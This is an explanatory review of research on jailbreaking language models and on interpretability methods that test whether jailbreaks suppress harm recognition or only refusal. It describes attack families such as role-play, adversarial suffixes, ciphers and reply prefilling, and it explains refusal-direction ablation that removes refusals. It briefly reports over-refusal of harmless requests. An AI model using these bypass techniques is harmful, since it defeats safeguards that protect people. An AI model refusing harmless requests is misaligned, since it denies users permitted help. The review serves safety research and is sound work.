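# Do Jailbreaks Stop a Language Model from Recognizing Harm? Evidence from Probes and Attention

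## How models refuse, and two accounts of why refusal fails

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn would help someone commit a crime or hurt people. Developers therefore train them to refuse requests for such information, and people have been finding ways around that training since ChatGPT came out. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a definition exact enough to test. An attacker who wants an answer to a restricted prompt P submits a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P, whatever the answer's quality.

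P′ usually still contains P, possibly in a disguised form. The request is the part of a prompt that states the harmful aim, and the wrapper is all the text that an attack adds around it. Researchers have examined the internals of models under four broad families of attack. Role-play and persuasion place the request in a fictional scene or give a reason for granting it. Attention-diverting suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that draw the model's processing away from the request. Nested or long tasks embed the request in a puzzle or another lengthy task. Ciphers and unfamiliar languages express the same aim in a form that safety training seldom covered.

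Besides training models to refuse, companies filter inputs and outputs, and some run monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The nonprofit found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These figures are for whole systems, safeguards included, so they don't show whether a model that complied had failed to recognize the harm or had recognized it and answered anyway.

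Counting refusals cannot show which account is right, because both failures look the same in the output, as Weng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. Researchers have to examine the numbers inside the model. Outsiders can examine them only in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and nearly all the internal evidence comes from open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

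### From tokens to a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces its reply one token at a time. It first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer adjusts it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state.

The adjustments are additions. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, a layer takes the hidden states h and does two things (simplified here by leaving out a rescaling step):

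h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer repeats this step, so the hidden state at any depth equals the token's original numbers plus everything the modules have added since. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much a single module contributed to a refusal.

An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from other tokens to the current one. The head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from every token it can read, scores each key by its dot product with the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much information the head copies from each token. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the hidden state of one token, using the information that heads have already copied there, without reading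 other tokens. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads copy the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to the same token, and an MLP combines them into a feature for the landmark.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token of the reply. Attention heads can read only from the current token and earlier ones, a restriction that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) includes in its formula for the attention update. Jailbreak text placed after the request therefore cannot change the request's hidden states, only what later tokens take from them, while a fictional scene placed before the request can change the hidden states themselves. Because the first word of the reply depends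 on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, information about harm in the request can cause a refusal only if it reaches that point.

### Where refusal comes from

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. In the second, the developer usually trains the model on example replies, then on human preferences between replies, to make it helpful, honest and harmless (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*). Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model which requests to refuse.

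For years the standard method was refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company changed its method with GPT-5 because many questions have both innocent and dangerous uses, and a model that can only comply fully or refuse handles them badly. The newer training penalizes unsafe replies according to their severity and rewards safe ones for being helpful, so a model may now partly answer questions it would once have refused. Most studies of model internals still measure outright refusal.

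In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a model trained this way produces a refusal. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their employer. They built an approximate copy of the model out of more interpretable parts, called features, traced how these features affected one another, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model. Their example was a request for an advertisement that recommended using two household cleaners together. Each product is harmless enough to advertise alone, but mixing them produces a toxic gas, so the model can recognize the danger only by connecting the two.

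Across many prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers fed into general "harmful request" features, which in turn fed into refusal. The features for particular dangers mostly responded to text of the kind used in pretraining, but a set of features learned only from pretraining text contained very few related to refusal. They tentatively suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories of harm and later training connects these to refusal. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But it agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding, by other methods, that information about harm was already readable in open-weight models before safety training.

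To refuse a harmful request, a model has to decode the words, represent the harm in its hidden states, carry that information to the end of the prompt, and there make refusal words more likely than compliant ones. In this literature, harm recognition means that the hidden states contain information separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The term does not imply awareness or moral judgment.

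### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The two best-known explanations of jailbreaks predate nearly all of this work on model internals. Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. With their strongest combination of attacks, GPT-4 answered 30 and Claude answered 26.

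Wei and colleagues' first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. Some attacks, for example, give innocent-looking instructions about wording that leave little room for a refusal. Ignoring them goes against the model's training to follow instructions, and breaking off a reply that has begun compliantly goes against its training to continue text plausibly. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions and kept the rest of the prompt. On-topic answers fell from 8 to 0 with GPT-4 and from 5 to 0 with Claude. When they replaced the key phrase in a related attack with a neutral one, the count fell from 7 to 2 with GPT-4, though the attack had never worked on Claude. The numbers are small, but because the rest of the prompt stayed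 the same, the reversal shows that a long or odd prompt was not enough by itself.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. The standard example is a request written in an encoding that the model learned to read from internet text. When both the request and the reply were encoded, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Claude answered 12. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one and gave 29 unclear replies, apparently because it lacked the ability that made the other two models vulnerable, which was reading the encoding.

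*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides more recent support from simulated drone flight and from office tasks for a language-model agent. In both settings, student models learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The students matched both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to reproduce on new tasks. This is the asymmetry Wei and colleagues had proposed, although it concerns new tasks rather than disguised requests.

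Wei and colleagues also concluded that larger models alone will not solve the problem. They argued that the usual training objective contains terms that hold a model close to its pretrained behaviour, so the conflict remains at any size, and that a more capable model has more abilities to exploit. Later evidence supports the conclusion that larger models alone are not enough. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that capability scores correlated only weakly with resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, or about a tenth of the variation). Such a weak correlation also gives no reason to think that larger models are more vulnerable overall. The time some systems resisted jailbreaks rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which Davies attributed to engineering effort, but all of them eventually broke.

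In the 2023 results, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It also refused when Wei and colleagues put a harmless question into the same role-play wrappers. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse based on the wrapper, regardless of the request inside. A model trained this way can refuse every role-play attack without recognizing any harm.

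Peláez-González and colleagues restate both explanations in terms of training data. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful responses overlap, and mismatched generalization arises where pretraining text has no counterpart in the preference data. They add a third explanation, lack of robustness, in which some harmful requests fall within the range of safety training, but nearby examples are so sparse that a small disturbance makes the model answer. This fits the meaningless suffixes better than either older explanation, but it does not specify which step in the refusal process the disturbance disrupts.

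### What the accounts imply inside the model

All of these accounts explain a model's behaviour by how it was trained. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could offer only "indirect confirmation" because they lacked access to the internals of GPT-4 and Claude. Their ideas still have implications for what a researcher should find in the hidden states.

If competing objectives are to blame, information about harm should remain at normal strength, but a push towards compliance should outweigh the push towards refusal. Strengthening either side should also be able to change the result. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, using two models of 7 billion parameters and an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text already under way. They switched off individual attention heads, and called a head a safety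 head if the attack then succeeded more often and a continuation head if it succeeded less often.

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 16% of the requests in AdvBench, a common test set. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This looks very much like competition between the two kinds of head. The results call for some caution because the researchers had originally sorted the heads by their effect on the attack's success. They also limited each reply to 32 tokens, which shows little more than whether the model starts to comply. Competition between the heads also does not by itself establish that the hidden states represented the harm.

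Mismatched generalization is harder to translate into a claim about what happens inside the model, because safety training could fail to generalize in two ways. The hidden states of a disguised request may lack the information that marks a plain one as harmful. Or the information may be there, but safety training never connected it to refusal for inputs of this form.

The encoding results show that behaviour does little to separate the two accounts. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request and left the reply in ordinary text, GPT-4 refused 28 times out of 32. If the encoding had hidden the harm, the attack should have worked. So GPT-4 may well have recognized the harm and failed to refuse only when the reply had to be encoded too. But it may equally have refused because encoded text looks suspicious, as Claude refused harmless role-play, and its replies would be the same in either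 case.

The two accounts differ only if a model can recognize harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides the main evidence that models can do this. Pushing the hidden states along one direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along another tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgment of harm.

Intact recognition of harm is weaker evidence for competing objectives than it may appear. If a jailbreak works while the harm signal stays strong, the refusal may have been outweighed, or it may never have started. A classifier trained to read harm from hidden states cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to measure the push towards refusal, and preferably alter it to see the effect.

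### Four possible outcomes

With those distinctions made, a prompt that fails to draw a refusal can leave the model in one of four conditions.

| Outcome | Information about harm | Push towards refusal | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand the input | Absent, along with the rest of the meaning | Absent | Neither; the ability is missing |
| Recognition is weakened | Reduced, though the model can do the task | Weak, for lack of a signal | Mismatched generalization |
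| Recognition does not reach refusal | Present | Absent or weak | Mismatched generalization |
| Refusal is formed and overridden | Present | Present but outweighed | Competing objectives |

The top row is seldom a successful jailbreak, but it can be counted as one if a study treats every reply without a refusal as a success. For one simple cipher, Wei and colleagues labeled 29 of Claude's 32 replies and 20 of GPT-4's as unclear.

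*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attack that supplies the opening of the reply. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, refused every harmful request without the attack and answered 97 out of 100 with it. The harm signal stayed strong, which rules out the top two rows in that case. Under a milder version of the attack, however, the signal's strength varied between requests and helped predict which ones the model would refuse. The AUROC for this prediction was between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

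Attacks also differ. *HARC* (2026) compared three well-known ones by how far each moved the hidden states towards harmfulness and towards refusal. A role-play persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal unchanged. An attack written as computer code lowered both. Under an automated attack called PAIR, the harmfulness signal went negative, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. The table does not include this combination.

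Within a single reply, a model can go from not recognizing harm to recognizing it and answering anyway. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku that never stated the dangerous word and made the model work it out from other words. The model assembled the word piece by piece, and none of its features represented the whole word until it had written it. Even then, the features for harmful requests barely responded, because the model had not connected the object with the instruction to explain how to make it. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for that combined idea, the model could refuse at once. Without this intervention, it began to explain. Features for the dangerous activity then reached about 80% of their usual strength, but the chance of switching to a refusal at that point was only around 5%, and the model finished the sentence before refusing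 to continue. A measurement at the end of the prompt would therefore have missed that the model recognized the harm a few words into its reply and continued anyway.

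## How recognition, refusal and attention are measured

Every token has its own hidden state at every layer, so a researcher measuring something inside a model has to choose a layer and a token. Researchers can usually try every layer. The choice of token needs more thought, because it can determine whether a jailbreak appears to have removed the model's recognition of harm or only its refusal.

### Which token to read

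Chat models receive the user's message inside a template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. Researchers mostly read the hidden state at either the last token of the message or one of the template tokens after it, often the last token of the prompt. Attention heads can bring information about the whole request to any of these positions, but the model also uses the final one to predict the first word of its reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that hidden states at the final position group prompts by whether the model will refuse, while those at the end of the message group them by harmfulness. A classifier trained at the final position may therefore be detecting an upcoming refusal rather than harmfulness. If so, its score will fall when a jailbreak prevents the refusal, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that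 the model no longer recognizes the harm.

Reading the hidden state at an earlier token can mislead in the opposite direction. A suffix cannot change the hidden states of the request before it, so a harm signal measured at the request's last word will be equally strong with or without the suffix. To test whether recognition survived the attack, the researcher has to read a token that comes after the suffix. The last token of a message may be a full stop in one prompt and a noun in another, and its hidden state partly reflects which token it is. Comparisons are cleaner at template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

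The best position also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B. In models that reason before answering, thousands of tokens may separate the prompt from the answer. Weng and colleagues read the position just before the first visible word of the answer.

### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

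ŷ = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model, until harmful prompts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.

The researcher then uses the probe to score prompts that were not in its training data. Weng and colleagues report the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

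The AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If a wrapper halved all five scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful prompt. The AUROC also depends on which harmless prompts are in the comparison, and a high value may mean only that the harmful and harmless prompts use different words. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. To check this, Weng and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these performed close to chance.

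Some probes are small neural networks, which can find patterns that no weighted sum can express. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites the concern that a complex probe may infer features the model does not use. This is less of a concern with a linear probe, but if a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a more complicated form.

What a probe measures also depends on its labels. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, instead of whether a request was harmful. They used 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods on five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. On attack methods left out of training, they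 often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Alternatively, the probes may have partly learned which wrappers tend to work, which would not help with a new wrapper.

A probe can read either the whole hidden state or only what one module adds to it. If a probe on a module's output has a high AUROC, the output contains information about harm, but that information may already have been in the hidden state. Weng and colleagues therefore also compare the AUROC of the hidden state before and after each module's update. A module that only repeats existing information barely raises the AUROC.

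### The refusal direction

Researchers can also find a direction in hidden-state space without training a classifier. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts

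r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Here ‖r‖ is the length of r, and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They computed such a vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then used 32 further prompts of each kind to pick the vector that was best at turning refusal off and on without otherwise changing the model's behaviour. Selecting the vector by its effect on refusal justifies calling it a refusal direction, since the averages alone give only a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ.

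To turn refusal off, they used ablation:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

The dot product r̂·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along the direction r̂. Subtracting that component removes the direction and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer and every token so that no module could reintroduce the direction. To induce refusal, they added the vector r at every token, but only in the layer it came from (h′ = h + r). This moves the hidden state of a harmless prompt towards the average for harmful prompts.

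They ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga and answered that yoga can be dangerous.

Ablation could also stop refusals by damaging the model, so Arditi and colleagues compared the models' general abilities before and after. With the direction permanently removed, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers note that TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to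 what models refuse to discuss.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering. Ablating the direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut the share of harmless requests answered from 94% to 1%. The causal link between the direction and refusal is therefore well supported in open-weight models, including at least one that reasons.

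It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Later studies separated it from a harmfulness direction, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the two almost at right angles in GPT-OSS. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but some components of refusal remained after ablation. A single direction therefore seems better suited to controlling refusal than to fully describing it.

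The formula's result also depends on how researchers sort the prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. If the model answers a harmful request, that request belongs to the harmful group in Arditi and colleagues' comparison but to the non-refused group in this one.

### Projection and cosine similarity

Once researchers have a direction, they can measure how strongly a prompt's hidden state expresses it. Two measures are common:

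projection = h·r̂

cosine similarity = (h·r̂) / ‖h‖

Projection is how far the hidden state extends along the direction. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the hidden state's length, so it depends only on the angle between the hidden state and the direction, and ranges from −1 to 1.

The difference is easiest to see if hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), so the harm direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). The first number represents the harm signal and the second represents everything else. If an attacker wraps a harmful request in a long story, the story adds content without changing the harm signal, so the hidden state moves from (3, 1) to (3, 4).

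| Prompt | Hidden state | Length | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Plain harmful | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Wrapped harmful | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |

Wrapping the harmful request leaves its projection onto the harmfulness direction unchanged, so a probe that uses this projection would give the wrapped and unwrapped requests the same score. The cosine similarity falls by more than a third, to below that of an average harmless prompt, but only because the added content makes the vector longer.

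A falling cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped recognizing harm. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a marked fall under jailbreaks and concludes that they inhibit the refusal direction. That may be right, but the fall alone does not show it. Arditi and colleagues also used cosine similarity, but with a control. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The similarity stayed high with the random suffix but dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial one. Extra text alone cannot explain the drop, although the two suffixes may have increased the hidden state's norm by different amounts. The result comes from one adversarial suffix and one small model.

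There are still good reasons to use cosine similarity. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) shows that it removes differences in vector length that would distort comparisons between groups of texts. *COSMIC* (2025) uses it because it captures changes in direction but not in size. Models also typically rescale the hidden state before each module processes it, so the same signal is weaker when it reaches the next module if the vector is longer. A fall in cosine similarity can therefore mean that the signal has less influence over the reply, even though it's still fully readable.

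Projection is better for tracing where a signal comes from, because the projection of the residual stream is the sum of the projections of everything the modules have added to it. However, zero is not a neutral value, as the harmless average in the example has a projection of 1. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) adjusts for this by subtracting each attention head's average score on harmless prompts and dividing by the standard deviation of its harmless-prompt scores.

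### Refusal writing

Weng and colleagues measure the push towards refusal through the words a model is about to produce. They take a hidden state from partway through the model and convert it into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the final hidden state. They then compare refusal words with compliance words:

refusal evidence = log(sum of e^z over refusal words) − log(sum of e^z over compliance words)

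The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' total probability to the compliance words' total probability. If refusal words have a probability of 60% and compliance words 20%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A module's refusal writing is the score after its update minus the score before it. Some modules may raise the score for every prompt, so Weng and colleagues also subtract a module's average refusal writing on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones.

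The measure depends on the chosen words, so it would miss a cautious reply that begins with a different word. Readings from early layers are probably also less reliable, because the model learned this conversion for its final layer.

### Attention share

Let q be an attention head's query at the position being read and k_i the key of token i. The head's scores and weights are then as follows, and the second step is called the softmax:

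s_i = q·k_i / √d

α_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all visible tokens j)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The attention share p is the sum of α_i over the tokens of the request. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) defines the attention rate as the share under an attack divided by the share for the request alone.

Since the weights always add up to 1, any added text takes some attention from the request. Suppose a prompt has 20 request tokens and 20 template tokens, all with equal scores, so the request's share of attention is 0.5. If a wrapper adds 60 more tokens with the same score, the share falls to 0.2 and the attention rate is 0.4, even though the request tokens' scores haven't changed. A fair test needs a comparison with other text of the same length. For suffix attacks, Hu and colleagues partly provide this by comparing the beginning and end of an automated search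 that keeps the suffix at 60 tokens.

For requests hidden in puzzles, Zhao and colleagues divide the attention on the request by the attention on the puzzle, measured from the last token of the response. Their figures aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who use a different measure.

Attention weights also leave out what the head copies. Yin and colleagues write a head's output as the sum of α_j W x_j, where x_j is the hidden state of token j and W is a fixed matrix that selects and transforms the information copied from it. A large weight has little effect if W x_j is small. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore use a dominance score that includes the copied content. For one layer, they add up everything that its heads copy from a stretch of text, Y_T, and compare it with everything the heads copy from all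 tokens, Y:

dominance = (Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, though a stretch of text can score below zero if its contribution opposes the total. Dominance is a better guide to influence than attention share, but it does not measure how later modules use the copied information.

### Attention knockout and activation patching

Attention knockout cuts the connection between two groups of tokens by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax. Their weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. Ben-Tov and colleagues applied this in every layer to 1,000 successful suffix attacks. They cut the connection from the suffix to one later part of the conversation at a time and counted how many attacks then failed. Since an attack might fail merely because the model no longer begins with a word such as "Sure", they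 repeated the experiment with a compliant opening already in place.

Activation patching copies part of one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves a hidden state from one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt twice, first normally and then with the saved hidden state in place of the original. If the patch shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, the saved state was enough to cause the change in that context.

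To study a jailbreak, a researcher could pair a plain request that the model refuses with a wrapped version that it answers. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, gives a common way to score the result. Applied to refusal, the logit difference LD is the model's score for a refusal word minus its score for a compliance word, and

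recovery = (LD_patched − LD_wrapped) / (LD_plain − LD_wrapped)

If LD is 4 for the plain request, −2 for the wrapped one and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

A prompt wrapped in a jailbreak is longer than the plain prompt, so most of their tokens do not line up, but both end with the same template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues used patching at these tokens. They took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same instruction, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded.

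Patching results depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the patched part and the scoring method, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes. Negative results, where patching leaves the answer unchanged, are especially hard to interpret. *PatchLens* takes them to mean that the information was somewhere else, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may do the same job, and that a hidden state from one prompt may not fit the context of another.

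### What each measurement can establish

When a probe works on new prompts, the hidden states contain information that separates the probe's classes, but the model may not use it. Kirch and colleagues tested whether models use this information by shifting hidden states along their linear probe's weights, h′ = h ± αw, where α sets the size of the shift, and by applying a similar method to non-linear probes. These shifts changed how often the models complied, and the non-linear probes gave larger and more reliable effects.

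Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. If removing the direction makes the model stop refusing, its refusals depended on that direction. This does not show what the direction represents, or whether a particular jailbreak works by weakening it, because an attack could leave the direction intact and interfere with a later step. Restoring the signal during the attack and seeing the refusal return would be stronger evidence that the jailbreak works by weakening it.

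Attention weight alone doesn't show whether information about a request's harmfulness is present in the model or whether the model uses it. A head can attend heavily to a request without copying anything about its harmfulness, or copy enough for a refusal while attending to it only slightly. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers were already debating by 2019 whether attention could explain a model's internal workings. A change in attention share is informative when a knockout or patch shows that it affects the reply.

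The result of even a sound causal test may hold only for the model tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models, each with 1 billion parameters and the same kind of safety training. The success rates of individual jailbreak prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Studies of model internals usually examine one released version of each model, so some of their findings may be specific to one training run.

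## The path from recognizing harm to refusing

In a chat prompt, only template tokens separate the user's message from the reply. These tokens add nothing to the meaning of the request, but when Jiachen Zhao and four colleagues deleted them, open-weight chat models refused far fewer harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they took this as a hint that refusal sometimes forms at the template tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the hidden states at the two ends of the template.

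### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a signal that tracks harmfulness usually tracks refusal too. To separate the two, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions. They averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. Then they took harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked which average each was closer to:

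score = cos(h, refused-harmful average) − cos(h, answered-harmless average)

None of these requests had a jailbreak wrapper. At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions grouped with requests of the same harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model had answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped with requests that had drawn the same response. The researchers also tested the tokens in between and a few earlier ones, but the last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model.

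The researchers raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model might still be sorting requests by harmfulness there but misclassifying the exceptions, answering a harmful request because it has grouped that request with the harmless ones. Distances between hidden states can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states.

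They computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different responses.

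### The reply-inversion test

They solved this by adding a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. A model that recognizes harm should then answer harmful requests with a word that sounds like agreement and harmless requests with one that sounds like refusal. The slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* give the following typical answers.

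| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse under ordinary conditions, but here it pushed the answer for harmless requests away from "No". A direction that only promoted refusal words would have pushed the answer further towards "No", so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction carries information about harm.

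The last column supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw from it. They argue that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because the answer for harmless requests stays at "No". But with harmful requests, the same direction turned "Certainly" into "No". It seems to promote the word "No" whichever answer is correct, so a model might have kept answering "No" about a harmless request even if its assessment had changed. A reader asked in an online discussion of the paper whether "No" counted as a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction elicits refusal words in a shallow way, and that without the two prescribed answers, a steered model sometimes declines to reply and sometimes says something like "No". The test shows that the two directions are different, but not whether steering towards refusal also affects recognition of harm.

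Other work also supports the separation between recognizing harm and refusing, though results differ between models. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) added a refusal direction to harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection that the models had not previously refused. Llama-3.1 then refused 96% of them, Mistral-7B 42% and Qwen-2.5 18%. The separation also varies by layer. In *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart in the late layers. Recognition and refusal would therefore be hard to tell apart in the middle of that model, even at a well-chosen token.

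### The two signals under jailbreaks

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues then scored three kinds of jailbreak prompt for harmfulness and refusal: adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. They call the scores the model's "beliefs", although each only measures which group of hidden states a prompt is closer to. The refusal score was negative overall, as expected for prompts that the models answered. The harmfulness score stayed high for some jailbreaks but not all.

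The clearest result is for persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2. A classifier that compared each prompt's hidden states with those of harmful and harmless prompts correctly identified 75% of them as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, identified 17.8%. In most of these cases, information about harm was still readable inside Qwen2 while it complied. The other quarter of the prompts looked harmless by this measure.

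The harm signal also remained largely unchanged when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many features for particular dangers fed into a more general refusal pathway.

### Which modules carry each signal

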